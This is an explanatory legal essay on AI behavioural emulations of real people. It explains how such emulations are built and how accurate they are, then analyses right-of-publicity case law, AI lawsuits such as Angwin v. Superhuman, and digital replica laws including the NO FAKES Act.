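# Legal protections against being modeled, profiled or emulated by AI

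## What is a behavioural emulation of a person, and where could the law step in?

A behavioural emulation is an AI system built to reproduce how one particular person speaks, reasons, chooses or reacts. Most emulations today run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Someone gives the model material about the person, such as interviews, posts, private messages or work documents, and the model produces what that person might have said or chosen. Researchers use emulations to stand in for survey respondents, and start-ups sell them for market research. Some people commission emulations of themselves. *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) mentions a chatbot that answers as a copyright lawyer called Paul and another that answers as the diplomat Vygaudas Ušackas.

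An emulation does not require the person's cooperation, and it is simple enough for a determined amateur to build. There is no single legal answer to whether the person can prevent it, partly because lawmakers have mostly dealt with pictures of people, recordings of their voices and files about them, rather than emulations.

### Profile, digital replica, emulation

A newspaper columnist might have fifteen years of columns online, a podcast and a busy social media account. A data broker can turn that material into a profile, a set of recorded or inferred facts and predictions about her, such as that she lives in Bristol, has two children, probably votes Green and responds to discounts. A profile need not be able to speak or act as she would. A sound studio can use the podcast to make a digital replica, which is a realistic computer-made imitation of a person's voice or visual appearance. Most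 recent statutes address digital replicas. The replica reads out whatever script the studio types, which may not resemble anything she would say. A behavioural emulation produces words that resemble hers, and it needs neither her face nor her voice. If asked about a housing bill she has never mentioned, it writes a paragraph with her usual suspicion of ministers, her usual joke about trains and, perhaps, the position she would have taken.

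A product can combine all of this. Jurcys and colleagues use "AI twin" as an umbrella term that covers appearance and voice as well as knowledge, personality and values. The narrower term, "behavioural emulation", is more useful for legal purposes because a statute about faces and voices may not cover a text chatbot.

The line between a profile and an emulation is less clear than the columnist suggests. In the first version of the study that became Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the researchers had a language model write notes on each participant in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. They then gave the relevant notes to the model that predicted the participant's survey answers. Those notes were both a profile and part of an emulation. An emulation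 can also be used to produce a profile, by asking it five hundred questions and recording the answers.

### How someone builds one

Building an emulation starts with collecting data about the person, and some sources require more of their help than others. Park and colleagues paid participants to talk for about two hours to an AI voice interviewer, which produced about 6,500 words of transcript per person. Using existing messages requires no interview. For the system in Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), *Who are you?*, the lead author gathered 434,085 messages from his own conversations on six platforms, covering 2013 to 2024. He read some directly from his laptop and got others through download tools that privacy laws require platforms to offer. He consented to this use, but the 2,949 other people in those conversations had not explicitly done so, and he had sent only 38.9% of the messages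 himself. Exporting an archive may soon be unnecessary. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages, and the other party to a conversation gets no notice of it.

The builder then removes links and automatic notifications from the archive and, if careful, replaces names with codes. They can then connect the cleaned archive to a model in three main ways.

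The simplest way to emulate a person is to paste information about them into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, roughly 128,000 characters per person, and then put a new question to the model. The same unmodified model serves every participant, and only the pasted text differs.

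Ten years of messages is usually too much to paste, so a builder can have the system look up the relevant parts on demand, a method called retrieval. Wellyanto and colleagues' system worked like this:

1. It cut the archive into chunks of 500 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
2. It converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and stored the vectors in a database.
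3. When a new chat message arrived, it compared the current conversation with the database and fetched the 50 closest chunks.
4. It pasted those chunks into the prompt, next to the author's personality test scores, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography that he had written in an hour.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) had a language model condense a person's old conversations into "memories", merge related memories, then merge the results into general statements about the person's life. The resulting database holds sentences about the person that neither they nor their friends wrote.

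To fine-tune a model, the builder turns the message history into training examples, each made up of a conversation up to some point and the reply the person sent. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its replies come closer to the real ones. Shi and colleagues used a cheap variant that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file called an adapter. The computing cost less than five dollars, and 500 examples were enough to match the best model that relied on prompting.

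These methods capture different aspects of a person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared them on one volunteer's archive of 72,652 messages. They found that fine-tuning mainly reproduced style, while retrieval was better at reproducing opinions and preferences. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual reply that named a couple of genres, while retrieval alone named *The Lord of the Rings* in a generic sentence. Combining the two methods worked best.

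They also leave different things behind on the builder's disk, and much of the later legal argument turns on this.

| Method | What remains stored | If the builder deletes the source material |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The source text in readable form, plus any copies in the model provider's logs | The emulation stops working |
| Retrieval | Readable chunks, their vectors, and sometimes machine-written summaries of the person | The emulation works until the database goes too |
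| Fine-tuning | Changed weights or an adapter, which nobody can read like a message | The emulation goes on working |

The technical method used to build an AI twin seems to matter for rules about data, even if it may not matter for ownership. Jurcys and colleagues treat the method as irrelevant to who should own a twin, since different methods can reach the same result and today's will date quickly. But a demand to erase a folder of messages is much easier to understand than a demand to erase an adapter trained on that folder. It is also unsettled whether an adapter contains personal data at all under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed their processed messages and database when their study closed, and the version of the model they used has since been retired, so they say nobody can run the system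 again. An adapter for a freely downloadable model could be run indefinitely.

### How faithful emulations are

The best-known figure for how well models can emulate people comes from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who built models from two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults. The models scored 85% at reproducing the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes. This score is the models' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency with their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the share of answers the models got right was lower than 85%. On the same scale, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), models that had only demographic facts scored about 70%.

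Park and colleagues have since rerun the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview. They now report raw accuracy. Guessing at random gets 35% of answers right, always picking the most common answer gets 59.3%, and using demographic facts alone gets 60.4%, barely more. The interview raises this to 69.4%, and the interview and other survey answers together raise it to 72.8%. Participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. Several of the researchers have founded or hold shares in a company that sells such simulations. They disclose this and say that the study's design and data collection came first.

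Some of the smaller results matter more for the law than the headline result. When the researchers cut 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. When they reduced the interviews to bullet points, removing the participant's way of talking, it was still 68.7%. So for predicting someone's answers, as opposed to sounding like them, a fairly short account of their life provides most of the accuracy, and their manner of speech hardly matters. A right over voice or style would not obviously cover such a model. None of the extra material helped predict participants' choices in games played for real money, where the models did no better than a guess that everyone would behave like the average participant.

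Peng and colleagues got far less encouraging results. They ran 19 preregistered studies, meaning that they fixed and published the plan in advance, with 164 outcomes ranging from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to the intention to share misinformation. The correlation between people's responses and their emulations' averaged about 0.20 across the outcomes, where 1 would mean that the emulations ranked people perfectly and 0 would mean no relation. Using 500 answers from each person improved the emulations very little. On a scale of closeness where random answers score 0.629, the full emulations scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734.

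Part of the conflict comes from measurement. Peng and colleagues tested whether the emulations ranked people correctly on each question. The 2024 study used an easier test, correlating each person's answers across many questions. The questions differed as well. In a two-hour conversation about their life, a person states the answer to about one in ten of the survey items that Park and colleagues scored, and gives grounds for inferring another four in ten. Many of Peng and colleagues' studies were new and far from the material in the prompt. They also tried newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still found modest performance. I think the most plausible reading is that emulations do well near their source material and give more generic answers further from it.

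Shi and colleagues tested whether an emulation could pass for the person in conversation, which questionnaires cannot show. Their 114 participants chatted for three minutes with someone they knew or with an emulation of that person. The best fine-tuned system passed as the person in 44.44% of chats, against 25% for the best prompted model. The real people passed in only 70.53%. In Guo and colleagues' test, seven acquaintances of the volunteer picked the real replies more often than any machine's, while five strangers preferred some of the machine's replies to the real ones. The test had only one volunteer and a dozen judges, but the difference makes sense because strangers have nothing to compare the replies with and are easier to fool.

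Wellyanto and colleagues used a harder test, the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats with the target and an impersonator at the same time and has to identify the target. In ten rounds, the retrieval system and a friend of the lead author both pretended to be him, and the interrogators chose the system seven times. In twenty rounds, the system faced the author himself, and they chose the author thirteen times. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time in the first case and a quarter of the time in the second. In an earlier all-human version, groups of friends also did no better than chance, picking the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. The study had a single target and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, so we can infer little from it about the best that a builder could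 do today.

Its interviews with the players are more informative. The all-human groups relied on writing habits, personality traits and biographical facts, none of which is a name, a face or a recorded voice. Most groups used just four of the twelve signals that the researchers coded: word choice, character-level quirks such as typos and emojis, conscientiousness and extraversion. The system's replies often gave it away by excess, with too many emojis and "Yo bruh" used three times in the same format. It also ignored an insult that the author would have answered and a mention of a bachelor party in New Orleans that he picked up.

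### Where the law could act

A law can regulate some stages of making and using an emulation without regulating others. It can restrict collecting data, for instance by forbidding a firm to scrape a person's posts or a user to hand over a shared chat. It can restrict building the emulation, whether or not anyone ever uses it, or keeping the items listed in the table above, through duties to secure and delete them. It can also restrict private use, where only the builder consults the emulation; publication, which lets other people talk to it and perhaps mistake it for the person; and sale, which makes money from her identity. Finally, it can restrict using the output to make decisions about her, such as whether to hire her or what to offer her.

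A ban on building emulations would rule out every later use, including those that harm no one. A ban on publishing or selling them is narrower and easier to justify, but it wouldn't cover emulations that a company keeps for internal use, and a person can hardly object to a decision if she never learns that an emulation informed it.

Five cases make it possible to compare laws on the same facts:

1. *The named chatbot.* A company sells a text chatbot that advises under a living writer's name and in her manner, without her consent.
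2. *The talking avatar.* The company sells the same product with the writer's face and voice.
3. *The private forecast.* A firm models one person from her public posts to predict her choices in a negotiation, and never shows the model to anyone outside.
4. *The workplace stand-in.* An employer builds an emulation of a former employee from work messages and documents.
5. *The home-made chatbot.* A private individual builds a chatbot of a former friend from their chat history, for personal use.

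The named chatbot and the talking avatar differ only in face and voice, so any difference in legal outcome shows how much the law depends on these features. The private forecast is neither published nor sold. The technology also looks weakest here, given the results on games played for money, though a bad forecast can still keep her from getting a fair offer. The builder of the workplace stand-in already holds the material, probably lawfully. The home-made chatbot involves no business.

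Four kinds of law bear on these cases. Identity rights include the right of publicity and personality rights. The right of publicity, which exists under US state law, lets people control commercial use of their identity. Personality rights, found mainly in civil-law countries, protect a person's dignity, image, name and identity whether or not they have commercial value. Digital replica laws cover realistic imitations of a voice or an appearance. Data protection and profiling rules, chiefly the GDPR, govern what others may do with information about an identifiable person, including inferred information. Biometric laws cover measurements that can identify someone. These are usually measurements of the body, but some statutes also include behaviour, and it is an open question whether a way of writing could count.

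## Does the American right of publicity protect a personality?

The right of publicity is the broadest right that American law gives people over their own identity, and several people have used it to sue AI companies. The journalist Julia Angwin (2026) lists the elements of a claim under California's common law, or judge-made law, in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, her complaint against the owner of the writing software Grammarly. The plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity, that it appropriated her name or likeness to its own advantage, that she did not consent, and that she suffered an injury. The details vary by state, but most other states have similar requirements. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), most states accept claims over a name, likeness, voice or signature, and some add nicknames and other distinctive identifiers. Most also require that the use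 be for commercial or other advantage.

These lists do not include opinions, humour or ways of reasoning. Someone who objects to an emulation must therefore show that it uses her name, face or voice, or persuade a court that "identity" includes more than those. Judges have interpreted the word broadly since the 1970s, though mostly in disputes about advertising.

### From hurt feelings to property

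In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on its posters without her consent. The decision angered the public, and in 1903 the legislature passed what are now sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, which let people in her position sue. Courts in other states created a similar right as a branch of privacy law. The injury in these cases was the indignity of appearing in an advertisement without having agreed to it.

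A right to sue over hurt feelings suited private citizens better than baseball players, who were willing to appear on posters for money. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), one gum company had bought exclusive rights to players' photographs, and a rival then signed some of the same players. The rival argued that the players had only waived their right to sue over hurt feelings, so the first company had nothing to enforce. A federal appeals court held instead that a person has a separate right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant it exclusively to someone else. Judge Jerome Frank suggested calling this a "right of publicity". Moldawer (2025) argues that it has since become the strongest intellectual property right in the American legal system. That may be true for a celebrity's face, but it is much less obvious for anything else about a person.

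The right's double ancestry still causes confusion about whom it protects. The advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in *AI and Personality Rights* that most people's likenesses have no commercial value and that these claims are not designed for them. Angwin made a related criticism in a *New York Times* essay, quoted by FlowingData (2026), that some states cover only celebrities and some cover only advertising. Rothman (2026), a law professor who specialises in this right, replies in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes* that virtually every state gives some protection and that most state laws extend to ordinary people. Rothman seems to have the stronger argument about who may sue. But a plaintiff whose name has no commercial value will struggle to prove a large loss, and Angwin concedes in her own complaint that individual damages may be too small to justify individual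 lawsuits.

### How far "identity" stretches

Federal judges predicting what a state's courts would do decided most of the cases that widened the idea of identity. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a tobacco company made a television commercial from a photograph that included Lothar Motschenbacher's racing car. The company changed the car's number and added a spoiler bearing a cigarette brand, and viewers could not make out the driver's face. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Motschenbacher sue anyway, because some people had recognised the car by its unusual decoration and inferred that he was driving.

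Removing the name from an emulation does not necessarily avoid liability. An anonymous chatbot that keeps mentioning a writer's allotment and her feud with a particular minister might identify her as surely as the pinstripes on his car identified Motschenbacher. But the pinstripes mattered only because they identified him. They gave him no right in a way of decorating cars, and by the same reasoning a writer has no right in a way of arguing if nobody can tell it is hers.

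A phrase alone can be enough to identify a person. For years an announcer had introduced the talk-show host Johnny Carson with the phrase "Here's Johnny", and a Michigan company used it for a line of portable toilets. Carson won in 1983, although the company had used neither his surname nor his picture. The majority remarked that the company could have put his full formal name on its toilets without infringing, since that would not have appropriated his identity as a celebrity. *Carson v. Here's Johnny* is a useful precedent for a claim against a text-only product, but it concerned a fixed phrase that the public already associated with one man, whereas most of an emulation's sentences are new. A court might therefore give more weight to an emulation's use of a columnist's habitual joke than to many accurate predictions of her opinions.

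*Midler v. Ford* (1988) comes closest to emulation. Bette Midler declined to sing in a car commercial, so the advertising agency, which had permission to use the song, hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The Ninth Circuit held that sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product appropriate something that is not theirs. The agency had imitated Midler's manner of performing without copying a recording or using her name. A well-known writer could argue that imitating her prose is like imitating Midler's singing.

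She would face two difficulties. The court relied on the bodily nature of the voice, which it called "one of the most palpable ways identity is manifested", and prose is not part of anyone's body. Also, when the singer Tom Waits won a similar case against the snack company Frito-Lay in 1992, the company argued that it had copied only his style, and Waits's own lawyer agreed in front of the jury that the law did not protect style.

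The Ninth Circuit went furthest in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung's advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, could not sue under California's statute, because the robot was not her "likeness". The court allowed her common-law claim and refused to limit the right to a fixed list of forbidden methods, because clever advertisers would find one that was not on it. If the means do not matter, an emulation that makes its users think of one particular writer ought to infringe the right too.

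Judge Alex Kozinski dissented in 1993, when the full court declined to rehear the case. He objected that the majority had made it unlawful for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity. He pointed out that the letter board identified White, so the ruling gave her a right in what she did for a living. He also thought that creative work always borrows from earlier work and that property rights this broad would stifle it. The argument seems stronger for writing than for game shows, because columnists learn much of their manner from older columnists, who could sue them if manner were protected.

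In *Wendt v. Host* (1997), a company had opened airport bars modelled on the sitcom *Cheers*, under a licence from Paramount, and installed two animatronic drinkers. The actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger said the figures looked like them, and the Ninth Circuit let them put that question to a jury even though Paramount owned the characters they had played. The actors kept a claim over their physical likeness, but the characters' temperaments and jokes belonged to the studio. A written personality seems rather like a character in this sense, and its writer may not own the copyright.

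None of these decisions directly answers whether a manner of thinking can be part of someone's identity, but they do show that she would have to prove that an audience recognises her. That could be difficult, because a model that predicts her answers might contain nothing that anyone would recognise. Park and colleagues' models predicted survey answers almost as well after the researchers removed each participant's way of talking. Private people have the further problem that mainly acquaintances may recognise them. In Guo and colleagues' test, the volunteer's acquaintances identified his real replies more reliably than strangers did. Recognition by a few viewers was enough in Motschenbacher, but Midler's rule requires a widely known voice.

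### Shorter lists in the statutes

California's statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, covers a "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" that someone knowingly uses in products or to advertise or sell them. Courts have read the list fairly literally. Midler's claim under the statute failed because the voice in the commercial belonged to the other singer. Californians can also sue under the common law, the source of the wider idea of identity.

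In New York, sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law protect a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" against use for advertising or trade without written consent. The list does not include a way of writing, and the state's highest court held in 1984 that no common-law right of publicity exists alongside the statute. In 2018 the same court read "portrait" broadly enough that it could include a video-game avatar, but the actress Lindsay Lohan lost that case because the character was a generic young woman.

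The outcome can therefore depend on where the plaintiff lives. Most courts apply the law of the plaintiff's home state, wherever the company operates, according to the lawyer Schneider (2026) in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. Two writers could sue over the same product, one under New York law and the other under California law.

### What the AI lawsuits turn on

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, sold recordings to anonymous clients through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Lehrman was paid $1,200 and assured that the recordings were for research only. Sage was paid $400 and told that hers were test scripts for internal use. Both later heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast. They allege that the clients worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, and that Lovo was offering its subscribers clones of their voices under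 the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), the judge took these allegations as true, as required when a defendant asks for dismissal before trial, and allowed the claims under sections 50 and 51 to proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), he rejected Lovo's argument that a recent amendment on digital replicas of dead performers implied that the law no longer covered living people. He did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

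Lovo had given the clones invented names, so this claim rests on imitation alone, and it survived because the statute lists the voice. A company that sold a text emulation of Lehrman under the name "Kyle Snow" would have copied nothing on the list. Copyright would not help either, at least on this court's approach. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge held that copyright does not cover new recordings that mimic a voice without reproducing the originals. The actors' contract claims also survived, based on a few chat messages. Someone who hands over an interview or an archive can set terms in the same way, but most people who are emulated never dealt with the builder.

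In another case over appearance, Kyland Young, a former reality-show contestant, sued the maker of Reface, an app that swaps faces in pictures, under section 3344. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claim in September 2023 and held that copyright law did not displace it, according to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*.

Julia Angwin's lawsuit is the closest to a case about behavioural emulation. In August 2025 Grammarly launched Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. After a customer uploaded a draft, the software displayed notices that it was reading the text, finding experts and applying ideas from someone such as Angwin, along with a short biography of her. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name next to particular passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as inspired by her, and a button inserted sample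 text into the draft. The feature used the names of hundreds of people, including Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Angwin says that nobody asked their permission, and that she learned she was included from a news report on 9 March 2026.

She sued Superhuman, Grammarly's owner, two days later in federal court in New York. Schneider reports that the company disabled the feature the same day. Her proposed class action makes four claims: California's common-law right of publicity, section 3344, New York's sections 50 and 51, and unjust enrichment, under which Superhuman would have to give up what it earned. She relies on California law for people nationwide because, she alleges, Superhuman built the tool there.

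Angwin called the product "a deepfake of my mind" in her essay, which is excerpted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. The complaint similarly alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work and drew conclusions about what advice she would give, some of which she may disagree with. But all three publicity claims depend on the use of names, and the proposed class consists of people "who had their names used for Expert Review". The claims would hardly change if Grammarly had attached random advice to those names, whereas nobody would be in the class if it had run the same software without them.

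The complaint's examples suggest that the imitation was thin, since almost any editor might tell a writer to sharpen the opening. Superhuman could still be liable for selling advice under Angwin's name, even if it modelled her badly or not at all. The accuracy of an emulation matters little under the right of publicity, so a company may break the law by attaching someone's name to a crude emulation but not by offering an excellent one without the name.

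Superhuman has denied that the claims have merit, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*. In an interview discussed in The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*, its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, presented the names as attribution, saying that companies ought to credit people whose work they use. This seems a weak answer to the charge, because Expert Review put writers' names on advice they had never given rather than crediting them for something they wrote. In June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed the case before Judge John G. Koeltl and showed no ruling. The motivational speaker Tony Robbins brought a comparable case in 2025 over YesChat chatbots that offered coaching under his name.

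Lawyers differ on emulations that don't use the person's name. Schneider warns companies against replicating a recognisable person's writing style or editorial perspective, because courts have acted against uses that create an unmistakable association with one individual. He cites no case about writing, and the decisions that support him concern cars, catchphrases, voices and robots. Rothman thinks the law should let people write in another person's style where nobody is confused about source or endorsement. Both positions can be sound, since Schneider is advising cautious clients and Rothman is describing what the law ought to be. No court has yet had to choose between them for a text emulation.

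### When the emulation gets the person wrong

An emulation can also harm someone by attributing to her beliefs she does not hold. Angwin gives an example, which the Authors Guild repeats, of advice under her name that suggested adding an anecdote about a fictional person. She wrote that for a journalist this is "a deception that could end my career".

A false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, depends on whether consumers are likely to think that the person approved of a product or took part in it. Rothman considers this claim especially promising for people in Angwin's position. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, however, Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark and that the plaintiff need not be a celebrity, but he dismissed the actors' claim because their voices were mainly the product being sold, rather than a sign of who had made it.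 He relied on an older case in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not stop the use of photographs of him in a calendar, because the photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not indicate who had produced or endorsed it.

The seller of a chatbot could likewise argue that the name "Ask Jane Smith" describes the contents. That argument would be hard to maintain if customers believed Smith had helped make the chatbot, so a prominent disclaimer would help the seller. The disclaimer would help less against a publicity claim, where the main issue is whether she consented.

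Oetken also imagined a new voice actor who happens to sound like Lehrman. He reasoned that under the actors' theory, Lehrman could sue the newcomer for trademark infringement, and every creative worker could sue their doppelgängers. Writers with similar styles are surely more common than actors with nearly identical voices.

A false light claim requires the defendant to give wide publicity to a false impression of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The defendant must also have known that the impression was false or been reckless about whether it was. An emulation that shows a lifelong pacifist recommending an invasion might qualify, although a reply that one user sees in a private chat may not count as publicity. New York does not recognise the claim.

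Defamation requires only one reader, but the statement must damage the person's reputation, and the defendant must have been at fault. Invented quotations can meet this test. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst complained that a journalist had fabricated quotations from him, and the Supreme Court held that altering a quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes the meaning. But readers must believe that he said the words. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the output had seen the warnings about errors and did not believe it. Presenting a chatbot as a simulation provides a similar defence.

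All three claims depend on something false or misleading, so they are of little use to a person whose emulation is clearly labelled and represents her views accurately.

### The five cases

*The named chatbot* is probably unlawful in most states because the company uses the writer's name to sell a product without her consent. *Angwin* should test this point, subject to the free speech defences discussed in a later section. If the company removes her name and everything else that could identify her, she loses most of her claim, even if the chatbot gives the same advice.

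*The talking avatar* is an even stronger case, because both states list face and voice among the attributes they protect. *Lehrman v. Lovo* suggests that the company could not avoid liability by giving the avatar an invented name. Newer statutes on digital replicas add to this protection.

*The private forecast* mostly falls outside the right of publicity. The firm gains an advantage from its model of the negotiator, and it may type her name into a prompt every day, but no audience sees her name or likeness. Lawsuits against data companies show how much an audience matters. In *Martinez v. ZoomInfo Technologies Inc* (2022), a federal court refused to dismiss publicity claims against a firm that sells profiles of professionals. Orrick's *District Court allows state claims concerning the use of individuals' likenesses* (2022) reports that a California court did the same that year in a case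 about a website that had used people's details in "teaser" profiles to advertise memberships. By contrast, in *Cat Brooks v. Thomson Reuters Corporation* (2021), where the plaintiffs complained about the sale of dossiers on them, the court dismissed their publicity claim but let other claims continue. A vendor that advertised "a working model of Jane Smith" to her opponents would be more exposed to a publicity claim than a firm that built its own model and kept it private.

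Collecting her posts and training a model on them does not obviously change this. Some artists have argued that letting users put a name in a prompt is itself a wrongful use, regardless of the output, according to notes on a scholars' meeting (Tushnet 2026, *WIPIP Panel 3*). Tushnet, a law professor, doubts that people could have a right to refuse training based on their persona. The details of a life are facts, which newspapers also need to use, and people can't tell their own stories without telling parts of other people's. The right of publicity developed to control what a defendant shows or sells to others, and building a model doesn't involve showing or selling anything to others.

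Protection against *the workplace stand-in* depends on how the employer uses it. If it sends customers messages signed with the former employee's name, she has a good claim unless she signed a consent. Internal use is less certain. Schneider warns that a training avatar that looks like a former employee could create liability because several states define "trade" broadly enough to cover internal uses, though he does not say which. His example involves a recognisable likeness. If the employer instead builds a text tool called "Sales Assistant" from ten years of her emails, without using her face or name, she is unlikely to have a claim just because old colleagues recognise her turns of phrase, especially in New York.

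*The home-made chatbot* is the case the right is least likely to cover. The builder sells and advertises nothing, which rules out a claim under section 3344 or sections 50 and 51. There is a slim possibility of a common-law claim, because the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes appropriation as using a name or likeness for one's "own use or benefit", and the benefit need not be commercial. But it would be a stretch to apply this to a man talking to a copy of his former friend alone in his flat. If he posts the chatbot online under the friend's name, the common-law claim becomes more plausible, and so does a defamation claim if the chatbot invents confessions by the friend.

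## What do the new digital replica laws cover?

Since 2024, Tennessee, California, Illinois and New York have enacted laws specifically about AI imitations of people, and members of the US Congress and the Danish government have proposed more. Several go further than the right of publicity by covering songs and films as well as advertisements, and some by protecting people whose identity has no commercial value. But the new provisions all concern how a person looks and sounds, so none covers a chatbot that imitates someone only in writing.

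### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S. 4591, would create a federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text in June 2026, and the replacement is the version that matters. Under its definition, a digital replica must meet five conditions:

1. It is newly created by a computer.
2. It is a "highly realistic electronic representation".
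3. People can readily identify it as an individual's "voice or visual likeness".
4. It is embodied in a sound recording, an image, an audiovisual work or a "transmission".
5. The person did not really perform or appear in it, or someone has fundamentally altered what she did.

A text emulation fails the third condition. It might meet the fourth, because the bill does not define "transmission" and text sent to a phone is a transmission in the everyday sense. The bill does not define "voice" either, but a novelist would have a weak argument that it includes what critics call a writer's "voice". The drafters paired the word with "visual likeness" and wrote most of the bill around recordings and performances, and hardly anyone would describe a paragraph of prose as a highly realistic representation of a voice.

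The definition does not include names, so a company could call its product "Ask Jane Smith" without infringing this particular right. It could probably put a real photograph of Smith above the chat window, since a computer did not create it. An AI-generated portrait might be a replica, but the company could delete the portrait and keep the chatbot. The definition covers an avatar with Smith's face even if the avatar talks nonsense, and it excludes a text model however accurately the model predicts her opinions.

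The bill holds people liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. It also holds them liable for distributing to the public a product or service that is "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual", that has little other commercial use, or that the seller promotes for that purpose. A general voice-cloning tool does not become unlawful just because some customers misuse it. In most cases, the defendant must also have known that the replica was unauthorised or have deliberately avoided finding out.

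Neither of these includes building a replica and keeping it. A firm could clone a negotiator's voice, rehearse against it privately and then delete it without violating the bill. The committee's changes make this clearer. The original text had exceptions for replicas "produced or used" for purposes such as news and satire, which might have suggested that producing one for another purpose could infringe the right. The new text drops "produced" and describes the right as control over "the use of a digital replica".

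Where the bill applies, labelling a replica as unauthorised or made by AI is no defence, although a label would help against claims of false endorsement or defamation. An individual who infringes owes at least $5,000 for each work containing the replica, and a company that is not an online service owes at least $25,000. These minimums would help people who cannot prove a large loss, a difficulty Angwin raised in her complaint against Grammarly's owner. It is unclear how a court would count "works" when an avatar generates a different video for every customer.

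The exceptions cover news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as documentaries and biographical works that do not give a false impression of being authentic recordings. The committee added that someone who publishes a replica is not liable if its resemblance to a person is "purely coincidental" and that person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. This would protect a company whose synthetic voice accidentally matches that of an unknown dentist, but not that of a film star.

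The bill also bars a person from selling this right outright during her lifetime and limits any licence to ten years. The licence must be in writing, with her signature and a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". The chat messages in which buyers told Lehrman that his recordings were for research would not have met this standard for a licence to sell a clone of his voice. Licences under a collective bargaining agreement that covers replicas are exempt from these limits.

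One licensing rule is hard to apply to emulations. A replica made under a licence may stay in use after the licence ends, as long as the use is consistent with the licence's terms. This makes sense for a finished advertisement, which might otherwise have to be withdrawn and reshot. But a talking avatar makes a new recording every time someone asks it a question. Because the rule protects replicas already embodied in a work, it probably allows the old recordings to stay online but does not allow the avatar to keep answering, though the bill does not say so directly.

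### Its progress through Congress

Senators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, with a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8915. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes it as the fourth version in roughly three years. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

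On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but can be blocked by any single senator. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relying on Politico's reporting, says he objected on free speech grounds and was concerned that the law might cover satire from sites such as *The Onion* or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, the bill's other lead sponsor, answered that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

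An objection of this kind does not defeat a bill, but supporters then need time on the Senate floor for debate and a vote. Little time remains, because unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The act would take effect 180 days after enactment, so a bill signed in mid-December 2026 would not apply until June 2027.

### The states that have already acted

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added the voice to a statute that already protected names, photographs and likenesses. It defines a voice as "a sound in a medium" that people can identify with a particular individual, whether the sound is real or simulated. Because the definition covers only sound, it does not protect a novelist's literary voice. The act does not use the term "digital replica" or require high realism, so a crude imitation could infringe it if people recognised the voice.

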